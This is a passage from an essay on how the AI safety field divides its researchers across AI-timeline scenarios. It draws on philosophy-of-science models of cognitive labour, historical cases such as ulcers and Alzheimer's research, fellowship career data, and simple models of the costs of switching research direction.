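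A very large funder's money would also be hard to replace. If Coefficient Giving gave half of what it expects to give in 2026, the other funders in Manifund's comparison would have to increase their combined giving by about 59 per cent to fill the gap.

Funds that sold in August 2007 lowered the prices of shares that other funds held, which pressured those funds to sell too. But when a safety organisation closes, it does not directly reduce the money other safety organisations have. They may be able to hire its staff, and another donor's next dollar can do more good because better projects lack money. These effects should limit the damage if donors notice the funding gap.

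The field's recovery from FTX's bankruptcy is consistent with this. By McAleese's estimates, its staff nearly tripled between 2022 and 2025. The figures rule out a lasting collapse in the field's size, but they don't show which projects closed or how much larger the field might have become without the bankruptcy.

Another withdrawal could be worse if the donors who would normally step in lose money at the same time, like the firms that stopped trading against the rush in August 2007. Adding more donors gives less protection if most of them depend on the value of AI companies.

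Donors may also mistake a funder's shortage of money for a judgement on the work. If a respected funder leaves an area without explanation, others may assume it knows something bad and leave too, starting an information cascade. Investors can partly avoid the same problem with "sunshine" trades, which Khandani and Lo mention. The seller announces a large sale in advance so that buyers will not think it is acting on secret bad news. A funder cutting its grants could likewise say publicly whether it has run short of money or lost confidence in the research.

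Even a short interruption could do more lasting harm in research than in a market. Share prices recovered much of their loss in a day once buyers returned, but a research team may not re-form when funding returns if its members have found other jobs.

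## How scientific fields divide or crowd their effort

Scientists compete for credit, but research has no share prices to show when they are crowding together. Philosophers of science have built simple models to find out whether this competition spreads scientists across rival approaches or gathers them on one.

*The Division of Cognitive Labor* (Kitcher, 1990) begins with chemistry in the 1780s, when Antoine Lavoisier was challenging the belief that burning materials release a substance called phlogiston. In a hypothetical case, the evidence favours phlogiston by 51 to 49 in the morning, and an experiment at noon reverses the figures. If every chemist backs the better-supported theory, the whole profession changes sides at noon. Each chemist has reasoned well, but no one is left working on a theory with nearly as much support.

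### One molecule and two methods

The problem is easier to calculate for methods than for theories. In Kitcher's example, a community of chemists wants to learn the structure of a very important molecule as quickly as possible. Method I uses X-ray photographs, and method II uses guesswork and toy models. Everyone agrees that method I is more promising. If n chemists use a method, its chance of success is:

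p × (1 − e^(−kn))

Here p is the method's chance of success with unlimited staff, and k measures how quickly it responds to extra people. To simplify the algebra, Kitcher assumes that the two methods cannot both succeed. With N chemists in total, the community has the best chance when the number using method I is:

n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k

Suppose there are 100 chemists, p is 0.6 for method I and 0.3 for method II, and k is 0.05 for both.

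| How the chemists choose | Method I/method II | Chance that someone finds the structure |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone picks the more promising method | 100/0 | 60% |
| Each person seeks the best chance of winning a prize | 72/28 | 81% |
| A planner maximises the community's chance | 57/43 | 83% |

The middle row describes a community that Kitcher calls "ruthless egoists". Whoever finds the structure wins a prize, and everyone using the successful method is equally likely to be that person. When all 100 use method I, each has a 0.6 per cent chance of winning. The first chemist to switch to method II would have a 1.5 per cent chance, so she switches, although she thinks the method is worse. Others follow until the split reaches 72/28, when nobody can gain by switching. These egoists therefore do almost as well for the community as a planner would, and far better than high-minded chemists who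 all choose the best method.

Ambition is less effective at dividing researchers between methods when a method achieves little until enough people use it. Kitcher models this with an S-shaped curve. If each method needs 30 people to reach its full promise, a chemist who switches alone has a 0.1 per cent chance of the prize, so all 100 chemists stay with method I. The community's chance of success stays at 60 per cent, when it would be 90 per cent with at least 30 people on each method. Kitcher's remedy is a laboratory director who can move a whole team. A team of eight would gain by moving together, and individuals would then have a reason to join them.

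Kitcher also works out when a field should put everyone on one theory. Suppose that exactly one of two theories is true, with probabilities q₁ and q₂. Putting everyone on the true theory is worth u₁, and putting everyone on the false one is worth −u₁. Dividing people is worth u₂ if it settles the dispute and nothing if it doesn't. If p is the chance that a true theory overcomes its present difficulties once enough people work on it, dividing them is better when:

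p × u₂ > (q₁ − q₂) × u₁

If p is 0.5 and u₂ is half of u₁, the field should divide its people unless the leading theory has more than a 62.5 per cent chance of being true. The chemists, at 51 to 49, should therefore divide, but a field that is 80 per cent sure of one theory should concentrate on it.

A minority of researchers can help their field even when their position seems unreasonable. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists appeared to have shown that no force could move the continents. Alexander du Toit and a few other geologists kept developing the theory of continental drift anyway, and Kitcher thinks the field was better off than if they had given up.

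### Rewarding only the first discoverer

Scientists usually give credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first, and little or none to a rival who makes it a month later. Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, explains this custom as a way to distribute researchers efficiently. He argues that it suits goals where repeating a success brings society little extra benefit.

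Suppose two independent research programmes have the same goal. One has an 80 per cent chance of success, the other has a 20 per cent chance, and one more researcher would raise the chance of whichever programme she joined by 1 percentage point. Her work benefits society only if the other programme fails. She therefore adds 0.8 points to the overall chance of success by joining the stronger programme and 0.2 points by joining the weaker one.

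A system that rewarded every success would give her no reason to prefer either programme. If only the first success earned a reward, and each programme were equally likely to finish first when both succeeded, she would add 0.9 points to the stronger programme's chance of a reward, or 0.6 points to the weaker one's. The rule would make the stronger programme more crowded, but for a good reason, since she is more useful there.

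That defence assumes the first reported result is correct. Romero (2017), in *Novelty vs. Replicability*, argues that the priority rule systematically discourages scientists from repeating one another's experiments, because the second team to report a result gets little credit. A field that rewards only priority may therefore have too few people checking the findings that others rely on.

The models also assume that scientists know a great deal. Kitcher's prize-seekers know how many people use each method and how its chance of success changes when someone joins. The philosopher Michael Weisberg says on his research page *Division of Cognitive Labor* that he and Ryan Muldoon slightly weakened two key assumptions of the Kitcher and Strevens models and got qualitatively different behaviour. AI safety researchers have much less information, so those who wanted to leave a crowd for selfish reasons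 might not know which approach to switch to.

Viola (2015), in *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor*, argues that institutions inside and outside science, as well as competition, shape how scientists divide their work. A scientist who wants to try an unpopular method may have no laboratory that teaches it and no funder that will pay for it.

### When sharing results makes a field less reliable

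Prizes are one way to get people to test an option that looks inferior. *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (Zollman, 2007) describes another, in which everyone works on what seems best to them but sees only some of their colleagues' results.

In his example, four medical researchers compare a new treatment with an old one they understand well. They put the chance that the new treatment is better at 33, 49, 51 and 66 per cent, so only the last two test it. It is better, but both trials happen to point slightly the other way. Each result would have a 40 per cent chance of occurring if the new treatment were better and a 60 per cent chance if it were worse.

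If the researchers share both results, even the most hopeful one lowers her estimate from 66 to 46 per cent, and all four return to the old treatment. They learn nothing about the new treatment from further work on the old one, so they never discover their mistake. The chance that both trials mislead them in this way is 16 per cent. If the most hopeful researcher had seen only her own result, her estimate would have fallen only to 56 per cent and she would have run another trial.

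These researchers see all the evidence and interpret it correctly, unlike people in an information cascade, but they stop producing more of it.

Zollman then simulated groups of up to about ten researchers, with 10,000 runs for each arrangement. In every round, each researcher tried the treatment she thought better, saw her own results and those of the colleagues linked to her, and updated her beliefs by Bayes' rule. Groups arranged in a ring, where each person saw the results of only two neighbours, found the better treatment more often than groups in which everyone saw all the results, but they took longer. Zollman tested every possible network of six people and found the same trade-off between reliability and speed. In four of the five most reliable networks, removing any link would have split the group in two, while the fastest networks linked everyone or nearly everyone.

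In a follow-up in 2010, he found that stubbornness could have the same benefit, because people with strong initial beliefs keep testing an option after a few bad results. But researchers who are both stubborn and poorly informed may never agree. A field's differences need to last long enough for evidence to accumulate, and then end. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* argues that many things that help groups solve problems work this way, including people's reluctance to change what they are doing and errors in passing on information.

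The benefit of limiting communication depends on the values used in the model. In Zollman's simulations, the old treatment worked 50 per cent of the time and the new one 50.1 per cent, a very hard difference to detect. For *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017), Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor reran the model with other values. With ten researchers who each made 1,000 trials a round, the ring's advantage fell below 2 percentage points when the new treatment worked 51 per cent of the time, and disappeared at 52.5 per cent.

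Larger groups also gained little from limiting communication, even with the original tiny difference between the options. When Rosenstock and colleagues simulated 100 researchers, those who shared everything found the better treatment in 99.12 per cent of runs, compared with 100 per cent for those in a ring. Sharing everything took 20 rounds on average, and the ring took 1,977. Limiting communication helped noticeably only when there were few researchers, little data in each round and a small difference between the options. In other conditions it just slowed learning. Sharing everything was never more reliable in this model, although it was in related models where researchers explored more or where some tried to promote a particular answer.

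Rosenstock and colleagues are cautious about applying any of this to real science, because nobody knows which communities resemble which model. They mention two experiments with human participants that found some evidence of a similar effect. Even where inquiry is hard, they think there are better remedies than withholding data. Some people can keep exploring the less promising option, or the field can demand more evidence before abandoning an option, and either way everyone can still use all the results.

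### First, or in time

Kitcher's assumption that two methods cannot both succeed is artificial for chemists, but it roughly suits a choice between AI safety scenarios, since transformative AI can arrive early or late but not both. His assumption that everyone can recognise a correct answer fits AI safety less well. A chemist can check a proposed structure against the molecule, whereas an alignment method may pass every available test and still fail on a more capable system.

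The rewards also differ. In discussing rival theories, Kitcher imagines scientists who want to be remembered as early supporters of the winning one. A researcher preparing for AI in 2045 would wait about two decades for such credit, and might get none if her work helped prevent a disaster, since nobody would see what had been avoided. Until then, agreeing with her colleagues is safer for her reputation. The desire for credit could therefore keep AI safety researchers on the same scenario, even though it spreads chemists across two methods.

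Being first also matters less in AI safety than producing a method that works and that developers adopt before they need it. Later successes can add considerable value too. If two independent safeguards each have an 80 per cent chance of stopping a dangerous action, using both cuts the chance of failure from 20 to 4 per cent. The priority rule is efficient when later successes add little, and that condition holds less well here than in ordinary science. If the field gave all its credit to the first safeguard, too few people would build the next one.

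A deadline can still favour crowding. Suppose Kitcher's 100 chemists have only a tenth as much time, so each does a tenth as much work and k falls from 0.05 to 0.005. All 100 should now use method I, which gives a 24 per cent chance of success, compared with 21 per cent for the 57/43 split that was best before. With so little time, even the hundredth person on the stronger method adds more than the first person on the weaker one.

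The same is true of communication. If each round in the simulation of 100 researchers took a month, the fully connected group would need less than two years, while the ring would need about 165 years and be less than one percentage point more reliable. People who expect transformative AI within five years have good reason to share results quickly and to concentrate on the most promising methods. This reasoning applies to choosing among methods for the same deadline, but doesn't settle which deadline the field should prepare for.

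### The long neglect of stomach bacteria

Philosophers have often used peptic ulcers as a real example of too much communication among scientists. In the usual account, doctors in the first half of the twentieth century attributed ulcers to either excess acid or bacteria. In 1954 Eddy Palmer, a prominent American gastroenterologist, examined 1,180 people and reported no bacteria in the stomach lining, but his staining method was unsuitable for detecting the relevant kind. His study supposedly persuaded everyone to work on acid until the 1980s, when Robin Warren and Barry Marshall discovered *Helicobacter pylori*, the main cause of ulcers.

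Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, checked this account with a computer analysis of English-language papers from the decade before Palmer's study. They found that researchers had already largely abandoned the bacterial explanation. Palmer may have discouraged the few who remained, but he did not cause the crowding. Radomski and colleagues conclude that the case does not show that sharing results too widely causes harm, and think other historical examples may be hard to find.

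The crowd also had better reasons to focus on acid than it seems in hindsight. Early researchers had blamed the wrong bacteria, and others could not reproduce their results. Reducing acid helped patients. From the 1940s, surgeons could treat ulcers by cutting the nerve that controls acid secretion, which remained the most effective and reliable treatment until the late 1970s. Many doctors thought ulcers had several causes acting together, including stress, so few of them saw a simple choice between acid and bacteria.

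The usual estimate that three decades of research were lost to the worse explanation is probably too high, because it assumes that more work on bacteria would have succeeded almost at once. But researchers did neglect the bacterial explanation. Radomski and colleagues recount that Freedberg and Barron had found spiral bacteria in ulcer patients before Palmer's study and had warned about the staining method he went on to use, even though he cited them. Their study was small and inconclusive, and hardly anyone followed it up. A few more people might have been enough to test the idea properly while most of the field continued to work on acid.

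### Amyloid and Alzheimer's disease

For about three decades, the leading explanation of Alzheimer's disease has been that it begins when amyloid-beta, a protein fragment, builds up in the brain. Drug companies spent heavily on ways to prevent or remove this buildup, and a long series of drugs failed to help patients. In 2019 the science journalist Sharon Begley interviewed more than two dozen researchers for the news site STAT. Many said supporters of the amyloid hypothesis had made it hard to publish or get funding for other ideas, such as a role for infection.

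These accounts are evidence that rival ideas had difficulty getting support, although they come from people whose own work had lost out. They can't show how many years the crowding delayed a treatment, because that depends on whether another approach would have produced one sooner, and no rival has yet produced one.

Later trials partly vindicated the many researchers who had focused on amyloid. Lecanemab, an antibody that removes amyloid, slowed decline by 27 per cent over 18 months in a trial of almost 1,800 people with early Alzheimer's disease. The benefit was small, at 0.45 points on an 18-point scale, and specialists disagree about whether patients would notice it. American regulators gave lecanemab full approval in 2023 and approved a similar drug, donanemab, in 2024. Both drugs can cause swelling or bleeding in the brain.

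The approvals make it harder to call the amyloid hypothesis a dead end, but they don't show whether too many people worked on it. Even if amyloid is an important cause of Alzheimer's, the hundredth amyloid project may have added less than a fifth project on inflammation would have.

### The genes that biologists study

Genes allow a more systematic comparison because there are thousands of them and researchers can count the papers on each. *Functionally Enigmatic Genes*, a 2014 paper, reports that more than a third of protein-coding genes had almost no literature after two decades of intensive research, while a small set had a great deal. It leaves the cause open. Biologists may follow one another to fashionable genes, or the neglected genes may have unusual biology.

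Stoeger, Gerlach and colleagues (2018), in *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored*, found that a small set of chemical, physical and biological properties explains much of the difference in how much attention human genes receive. By adding what biologists knew about related genes in laboratory organisms, they could accurately predict how many papers had been published on a gene and when the first one appeared. They could also predict how much US National Institutes of Health funding had gone to research on the gene, and whether drug development had followed for disease-linked genes.

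This pattern can arise without biologists copying one another. If certain properties make a gene easier to study, many laboratories will choose it independently, and each new paper will give the next laboratory more to build on. The result does not settle whether the popular genes deserve the attention, since a property that makes a gene easy to study could also make it important.

Experiments that measure thousands of genes at once help to show whether scientists neglect some genes only because those genes do little. If so, the neglected genes should rarely turn up in the results. *Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline*, a follow-up from 2024, notes that they turn up often. Researchers tend to drop them when summarising and writing up their findings, and later studies rarely pick them up again. Scientists are therefore neglecting these genes after seeing evidence that they may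 matter.

Researchers at first kept to familiar genes even when they studied a new disease. *COVID-19 research risks ignoring important host genes due to pre-established research patterns*, from 2020, compared the early literature on COVID-19 with genome-wide experiments. Researchers had ignored genes that those experiments linked to the disease unless the genes were already well studied. According to the paper, it was not yet clear how important each gene was, or whether a paper that mentioned a gene had investigated its role in COVID-19. Projects on the ignored genes might also have been under way.

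These studies measure a mismatch between experimental evidence and later attention, but do not estimate how many treatments were lost as a result. Some of the concentration is surely sensible. A laboratory that chooses a familiar gene can use existing tools and compare its findings with earlier work, and changing topic takes time. One more paper on a well-studied gene can therefore be a better use of effort than a first paper on an obscure one, though this is less clear for the thousandth paper on the same gene.

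A similar test might be possible for AI safety's concentration on language models. Experts could rate a list of safety problems for importance and, separately, for how easy they are to study on public models. If ease predicted the number of papers on each problem much better than importance did, researchers would have reason to suspect that convenience was directing their effort.

### How cautiously chemists explore

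In 2015, Andrey Rzhetsky and colleagues tried to measure how efficiently scientists choose what to study. They built a network of chemicals from millions of papers and patents spanning 30 years of biomedical research, linking any two chemicals that a publication had connected. They then inferred which kinds of new links researchers preferred to look for. Most scientists stayed close to molecules that were already important and became more cautious over time. Links between distant or obscure chemicals received less attention.

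The team ran computer experiments on a sample of the network, comparing the scientists' typical strategy with thousands of alternatives. The typical strategy was efficient while the network was new, since important molecules were a good place to start. Once researchers had mapped much of the network, riskier strategies uncovered the rest much faster. Publishing failed experiments would also have sped up discovery considerably, because other teams could have avoided repeating them.

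The comparison measures how quickly scientists find links, but a link between two obscure chemicals may be much less useful to medicine than one more fact about a major drug target. Caution also makes sense for individual scientists, whose careers depend on steady output. The chemists' clearest mistake was therefore one of timing. Staying close to familiar molecules was a good strategy at first, but they relied on it even more after it had stopped being efficient. AI safety is still a young field, so today's concentration on language models could be the right way to begin but become a mistake if researchers do not branch out later.

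## How skills and careers become tied to one scenario

A field that starts with language models can branch out later only if enough of its people can change direction. That gets harder as they acquire skills, contacts and reputations that suit one scenario, and as organisations build teams around them. This growing difficulty is called lock-in, and it can keep someone in work for a whole career that they meant to do for two years.

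### From trainee to mentor

Many newcomers enter AI safety through short research fellowships, so their skills can start to become tied to one scenario there. About 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 cohort of one such programme, MATS, which made about 120 offers. The programme lasts 12 weeks, so trainees need projects that can produce results in that time. This favours experiments on existing models, although MATS also has a theory track.

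The selection process favours people who already fit a research agenda. For its empirical track, MATS gave research skill half the weight in an applicant's score. It then multiplied the research score by 1 if the applicant's experience directly matched the projects she wanted to join, by 0.85 if it was adjacent and by 0.6 if it was distant. An applicant from a distant area with a perfect research score therefore got the same credit as a directly experienced one with 60 out of 100. The rule suits a programme with no time to teach the basics, but it makes changing fields harder.

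A research area with few senior people can't train many newcomers, even if it is important. In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and found that a shortage of senior people who could supervise others was a major bottleneck. Suppose 380 researchers work on the early scenario and 20 on the late one, as in the earlier example. If the late team grew by 20 per cent a year and the early team by 10 per cent, it would take about 21 years to reach a three-to-one split. Retraining people who already work on the early scenario would be much faster, if they were willing.

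Employers choose who fills the jobs that funders help create. The employers MATS interviewed relied most on having worked with a candidate or on a strong reference from a colleague they trusted, ahead of credentials, interviews and even publications. They gave little weight to ordinary academic references because professors praise all their students. A candidate from another field may have done better research but know nobody the employer trusts.

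Former trainees also value these contacts. In a 2025 survey that 123 of them answered, MATS asked how the programme had helped. Better research or technical skill was the most common answer, with 32 mentions, but a stronger résumé, professional connections and a mentor's reference together received 75. People who had done well were probably more likely to respond.

Technical employers mostly want people who can quickly run experiments on an established agenda. But most technical organisations in the MATS interviews expect that people who create new lines of research will become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over more of the routine work. A newcomer who trains for today's vacancies could therefore find her skills less in demand whichever scenario arrives. These forecasts may be wrong, and MATS had not formally checked how accurate its similar 2024 report had proved.

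Some of the people hired then train the next group. Marius Hobbhahn went through MATS and now runs Apollo Research, which tests AI models for signs of scheming. He says Apollo almost certainly would not exist without the programme, and Apollo staff are now among MATS's mentors. Successful research areas grow this way, but it also means that the areas with the most staff now will have the most mentors for new researchers.

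### Where the graduates go

More than 80 per cent of MATS graduates stay in AI safety, according to Coefficient. MATS reports that 10 per cent of those who finished before 2025 have co-founded AI safety start-ups that are still active.

Careers can be less settled in the first months after a fellowship. MATS followed people who stayed for an extension of its spring 2024 programme. Within five months, 61 per cent were working full-time on AI safety: 33 per cent were doing independent research, 22 per cent were pursuing a doctorate and 6 per cent were at technical safety organisations. Another 17 per cent had not found a job by December 2024. Most had hoped to join a leading AI company, but MATS found no clear case of anyone who had planned to do so and succeeded. The group seems to have been small, and hiring has changed since, but the doctorates show that people can still take a slower career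 path after a short fellowship.

*Where do AI Safety Fellows go* covers 647 current and former fellows from nine programmes, including MATS. About 11 per cent did another fellowship afterwards, often staying within technical work or within governance. The author roughly estimates that 4.5 per cent worked at leading AI companies but not on teams explicitly devoted to safety. He compiled the career figures quickly, partly with AI tools, and regards them as a rough guide.

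None of these figures measures how many graduates are tied to one scenario. A person who has worked on interpretability since 2022 and one who has changed topics three times both count as having stayed in AI safety. *Impact Analyst*, a MATS job advertisement, describes the programme's understanding of even a simpler matter, its own impact, as "more qualitative than it should be".

### What people can take with them

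How badly lock-in hurts depends on which skills and contacts a person could still use elsewhere.

| What a person has built up | When it stays useful | When it loses value |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning engineering and statistics | In most scenarios where people still train and test AI systems | AI does most of the engineering itself |
| Policy drafting and knowledge of how governments work | Under several governments | Key decisions move to another country or inside companies |
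| Detailed knowledge of present model designs | Later AI has a similar design | A different design replaces it |
| Contacts in the current administration | The key decisions come before those officials leave | AI arrives under a later government |
| Several years of work instead of a doctorate | AI arrives soon | Later jobs require a doctorate or academic seniority |

The same job can provide both kinds of asset. An official's adviser learns how Congress differs from the executive branch and how to work with people who disagree with her. MATS found that employers want this kind of knowledge and that people mostly gain it through direct experience. Her knowledge would still be useful after an election that removed everyone she knew from office.

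General skills can lose value too. The employers told MATS that they expected less demand for junior technical work within two to five years, and that senior engineers were much better than junior ones at spotting bad code written by AI. Learning to judge whether an experiment is worth running may therefore be safer than learning to run it quickly, although people usually need to run many experiments before they can judge them well.

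### When a change of direction pays

A simple rule shows when someone should switch. Let b be the yearly value of her present work, a the yearly value of the new work, T the number of years left in which either can matter, and C the cost of switching. She should change direction if:

(a − b) × T > C

Suppose a researcher does 1 unit of good a year by studying today's language models, and could do 1.5 by working on ways to verify an AI treaty. To switch, she would need a year of retraining, which would lose her the 1.5 units she could have done that year if she were already trained. She would lose another 0.5 units from abandoned projects and contacts, for a total loss of 2 units.

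With ten years left, switching gains her 0.5 × 10 = 5 units, or 3 after the switching cost of 2. With two years left, it gains her only 1 unit before that cost, so she ends up 1 unit worse off. She breaks even with four years left.

If she thinks two years and ten years are equally likely, the average is six years, so she should switch. She would give up 2 units for an expected gain of 3, though there is an even chance that she will regret it.

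A person who always thinks AI is two years away will never switch. If this goes on for ten years, she will have done 10 units of good, when she could have done 13 by switching at the start. Each decision to stay was right given her forecast, but the forecast was wrong every year.

Experience also changes how long she needs to break even after switching. If she improves until her present work is worth 1.4 units a year, she needs 20 years. She is more locked in than before, but staying is reasonable while her expertise remains useful. If a new kind of AI then cuts the value of her work to 0.5 units a year, she needs only two years. Lock-in does the most harm when people haven't noticed that their work has lost its value.

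She may also care about losses that do not reduce her contribution, such as lower pay or status. If these raise her personal loss from 2 to 6, she will stay even with ten years left, although moving would do 3 more units of good.

### What switching costs scientists

Studies of other sciences give some idea of what researchers may lose by changing direction. *The pivot penalty in research* (Hill and colleagues, 2025) found that scientists' work tends to have less impact the further they move from their previous research. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (Xiang, David and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence for the explanation that these scientists' expertise, reputations and contacts are tied to their old fields.

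An anonymous reviewer praised the data in the pivot-penalty research but thought it should have explored the benefits of pivoting more (*Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"*, 2025). The reviewer also suggested that the timing of rewards or changes in what journals prefer might explain some of the results.

*Become a better you* (2021), in contrast, compares scientists' later papers with their earlier ones and finds that those who changed direction more were more likely to increase their average citations. Both findings can be true. A scientist's first papers on a new topic may do badly while later ones do well, and scientists may move mainly when they see an unusually good opportunity. Some may have moved to fashionable fields, where papers get more citations. Citations are also a poor guide to whether research makes AI safer.

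The penalty for switching fields is fairly small at the start of a career. Xiang and colleagues examined 171,347 applications for doctoral programmes at a large American university from 2013 to 2023. In 38.5 per cent of them, the applicant wanted to enter a different field from their last degree. After adjusting for grades and other differences, they found that a change of average size cut the chance of admission by 0.8 percentage points, from a baseline of 15 per cent. An undergraduate grade average 0.06 points lower on a four-point scale had about the same effect.

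Students who changed field also took longer to finish. At any given time, their rate of graduating was 10.7 per cent lower than that of students who had not changed. They published about as much and received about as many citations, and Xiang and colleagues found no reliable sign that they produced more outstanding work.

A recommender who already worked in the new field seemed to help. In the main analysis by Xiang and colleagues, such a recommender cut the admissions penalty by 74 per cent, but this result was not statistically significant. The effect was statistically significant on their two other measures. This fits what MATS heard about trusted references, so an introduction to a mentor in the new area may make switching easier even if the newcomer learns nothing from it.

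Established scientists seem to want a lot of money before they will change topic. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, studied how biomedical scientists responded when the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) offered grants for particular topics. They cared about the amount of money, but much more about how similar the topic was to their earlier work. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that being in the top percentile for this similarity had roughly 100 times as much effect on the chance of applying as being at the 80th percentile.

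*Scientist led or mission oriented* (Myers, 2019) estimates that a scientist would have to expect about $4 million to be willing to change her research by 30 per cent. Changes of that size were common in the data, but the sum was much larger than any of the NIH's usual grants. The figure doesn't measure the cost of retraining one person, since a grant also pays for the research itself. Biomedical scientists may have laboratories and equipment that suit one topic, so people who run experiments on computers can probably switch for less.

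Winning a grant did not redirect scientists for long. Myers compared applicants whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of winning differed because of unrelated budget limits. The winners published more, and their papers were closer to the topic the NIH wanted, but both effects faded after four to five years. Another study of targeted grants found that winners moved towards the topic no faster than applicants who lost, although applicants as a whole moved further than non-applicants. Scientists may apply mainly when they already want to change topic, or preparing a proposal may itself change their interests.

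Targeted grants can still be worthwhile. Myers found that they seem to attract more productive scientists, which may more than cover their extra cost. But he knew of no large funder that offered grants simply to help scientists change the focus of their laboratories.

These studies measure different things, so they cannot show exactly how quickly switching topics gets harder during a career. But they suggest that switching is common and manageable before a doctorate, and that an established researcher may need more than a new forecast or a slightly larger grant to change her topic.

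### Does short-timeline work stay useful?

Lock-in would matter less if work aimed at short timelines remained useful when AI came late, as Greenblatt expects. He thinks work for long timelines usually transfers less well to short ones, but he gives no data for this judgement.

Another advocate of putting short timelines first marked the same claim as uncertain but gave examples. Interpretability, scalable oversight and American regulation of AI could help on either timeline. Three other plans would do little if AI arrived in three years: running for local office as a first step towards national power, moving to a more influential country to gain citizenship, and slowly building an international regulator.

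The examples support Greenblatt's claim about how well finished work transfers, but they leave out the value of the work people could have done instead. Suppose a short-timeline project does 4 units of good if AI comes early and 2 if it comes late, while a long-timeline project does 0.5 units if AI comes early and 6 if it comes late. The short-timeline project keeps half its value if AI comes late, while the long-timeline project keeps only a twelfth if AI comes early. But if AI has a 25 per cent chance of coming early, the long-timeline project has the higher expected value, at about 4.6 units compared with 2.5. The short-timeline project is better only if the chance of early arrival is above about 53 per cent.

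Doctorates and field-building are among the things people give up when they plan for AI to arrive soon. If AI has not arrived by 2035, a researcher who skipped a doctorate in 2026 may still use the results she produced, but she won't have the students she might have taught as a professor, or the students they might have taught in turn. A civil servant who left after two years for an urgent project may have lost her chance of a senior post. Such losses are part of Ord's case for projects that take many years.

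A change in how people build AI is a more direct counterexample. Someone who spends five years working out how today's language models compute their answers might learn little that applies to a different design. The advocate who listed the transferable kinds of work made the same exception. Long timelines leave more time for a new design to appear, so the research best suited to AI arriving early may be the most likely to become obsolete if it arrives late.

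Some short-timeline work could also do harm if AI comes late. A critic told Greenblatt that Anthropic and others use the chance of early AI to justify being at the forefront, and then push the technology forward. Another reader replied that employees cannot slow an AI company down, so their reasons make no difference, and a third pointed out that those employees still choose to work there. If the critic is right, such work can speed up AI and leave people preparing for late arrival with less time than they were counting on.

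Long-timeline research might also help if AI comes early. *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* argues that people could hand unfinished research to AI systems once those systems can do research. Even an incomplete theory in agent foundations would give the AI a direction that humans had thought about, so people would rely less on the AI's own judgement. The argument applies mainly to work that humans can't hope to finish in time, since they can use interpretability or AI control research sooner.

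Readers objected that the leaders of AI companies might never devote computing power to an agenda they did not respect, although one reader thought outsiders could pursue it with publicly available models. Readers also objected that a misaligned AI might do the research badly or dishonestly, and that a half-finished theory could send the AI in the wrong direction. One critic guessed that short timelines would still make long-term research about ten times less useful, and thought researchers might like the handover argument because it lets them continue what they are doing. A tenfold loss would support Greenblatt's claim that transfer is uneven, but if the critic is too pessimistic about what AI could finish, the difference between the two directions may be much smaller.

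### Should newcomers plan for one date?

Newcomers have the least to lose by changing direction, so advice to them has an unusually large effect on what the field can work on later. One adviser worried that people were entering AI safety, coming to believe in short timelines, and dropping everything to work on agendas that might produce results quickly. He thought many of them lacked the experience to contribute much in the time they expected to have.

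He suggested writing down how likely AI is to arrive in 2027, 2032 and 2042, and the plan you would follow if you were certain of each date. You then estimate how much each plan would reduce the chance of disaster, multiply that by the probability of its date, and follow the plan with the highest result.

The exercise makes people compare careers that they might otherwise dismiss, but it can lead them to the wrong one. In the example below, a newcomer thinks AI will arrive in 3, 8 or 18 years. She can start work now and do 1 unit of good a year, train for two years and then do 1.5 units a year, or take a five-year doctorate and then do 2.

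| Plan | AI in 3 years (25% likely) | AI in 8 years (35% likely) | AI in 18 years (40% likely) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start now | 3 | 8 | 18 | 10.8 |
| Train for two years | 1.5 | 9 | 24 | 13.1 |
| Take a doctorate | 0 | 6 | 26 | 12.5 |

Starting now is the best plan for the first date, two years of training for the second, and a doctorate for the third. If she scores each plan only on its own target date and weights the score by that date's probability, the results are 0.75, 3.15 and 10.4, so the doctorate ranks highest. But the two years of training are better once she counts what each plan would achieve on all three dates.

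Greater leverage on short timelines could change this answer. If a year of work did more than about seven times as much good when AI arrived in three years, starting now would be best. The adviser's first concern also matters, because a beginner may do much less than 1 unit in her first year.

A supporter of earlier starts replied that people overestimate how much experience they need. A few people had made useful contributions within a year, though they generally already had a background in AI, and several respected senior researchers had only a few years of research experience. He also thought a researcher would be more useful as one of 300 than as one of 1,500. If returns are logarithmic, an equally skilled researcher would be five times as useful in the smaller field, so a newcomer would do better to wait if she could become more than five times as productive before the field grew that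 large.

Another reader objected to acting as if one were certain of a date. Someone who is sure that AI will arrive in 2032 has no reason to choose work that would teach her more about timelines, or about whether she would be useful if AI arrived at a different time. She may then know little more when she makes her next career decision than she did when she made her first. So a job that exposes her to several research agendas could be worth taking, even if she produces slightly less at first.

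It is also hard to say how long a newcomer should explore. One person used a rule from the mathematics of choosing the best candidate in a series, which is to spend about 37 per cent of the available time looking before committing. If dangerous AI were 15 years away, that would allow five to six years. But he had already worked as a software engineer, and counting those years left him only about three more. Counting his computer science degree as well left him less than a year. The rule also assumes that people cannot return to an option they have passed over, but researchers often can.

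Competition for places is another reason not to rely on one plan. The 2,200 applicants for MATS's summer 2026 cohort had, on average, about a 5 per cent chance of an offer, though strong candidates surely had a better chance. Someone who gives up a doctorate to prepare for such a programme should consider what she would do if rejected. She would probably have more options with strong engineering or statistics skills than with a project that only one group of mentors understood.

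## What a shared bet costs if the scenario does not arrive

A person who prepares for the wrong date wastes some of her work. If most of the field prepares for that same date, many people waste work at once, and few others will have done the work they skipped.

Diminishing returns and correlated failure are separate reasons to spread effort across scenarios. Diminishing returns, as in the example of the 400 researchers, favour spreading even for a planner who doesn't mind risk. Projects that depend on the same assumption all fail if it is wrong, which matters to such a planner when only one approach has to work for the field to succeed, or when a loss would end its ability to try again.

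### Three approaches to one problem

Suppose three approaches to a problem each fail half the time. If their failures are independent, all three fail together 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5 per cent of the time. If they fail in exactly the same conditions, they fail together 50 per cent of the time, so having three is no better than having one.

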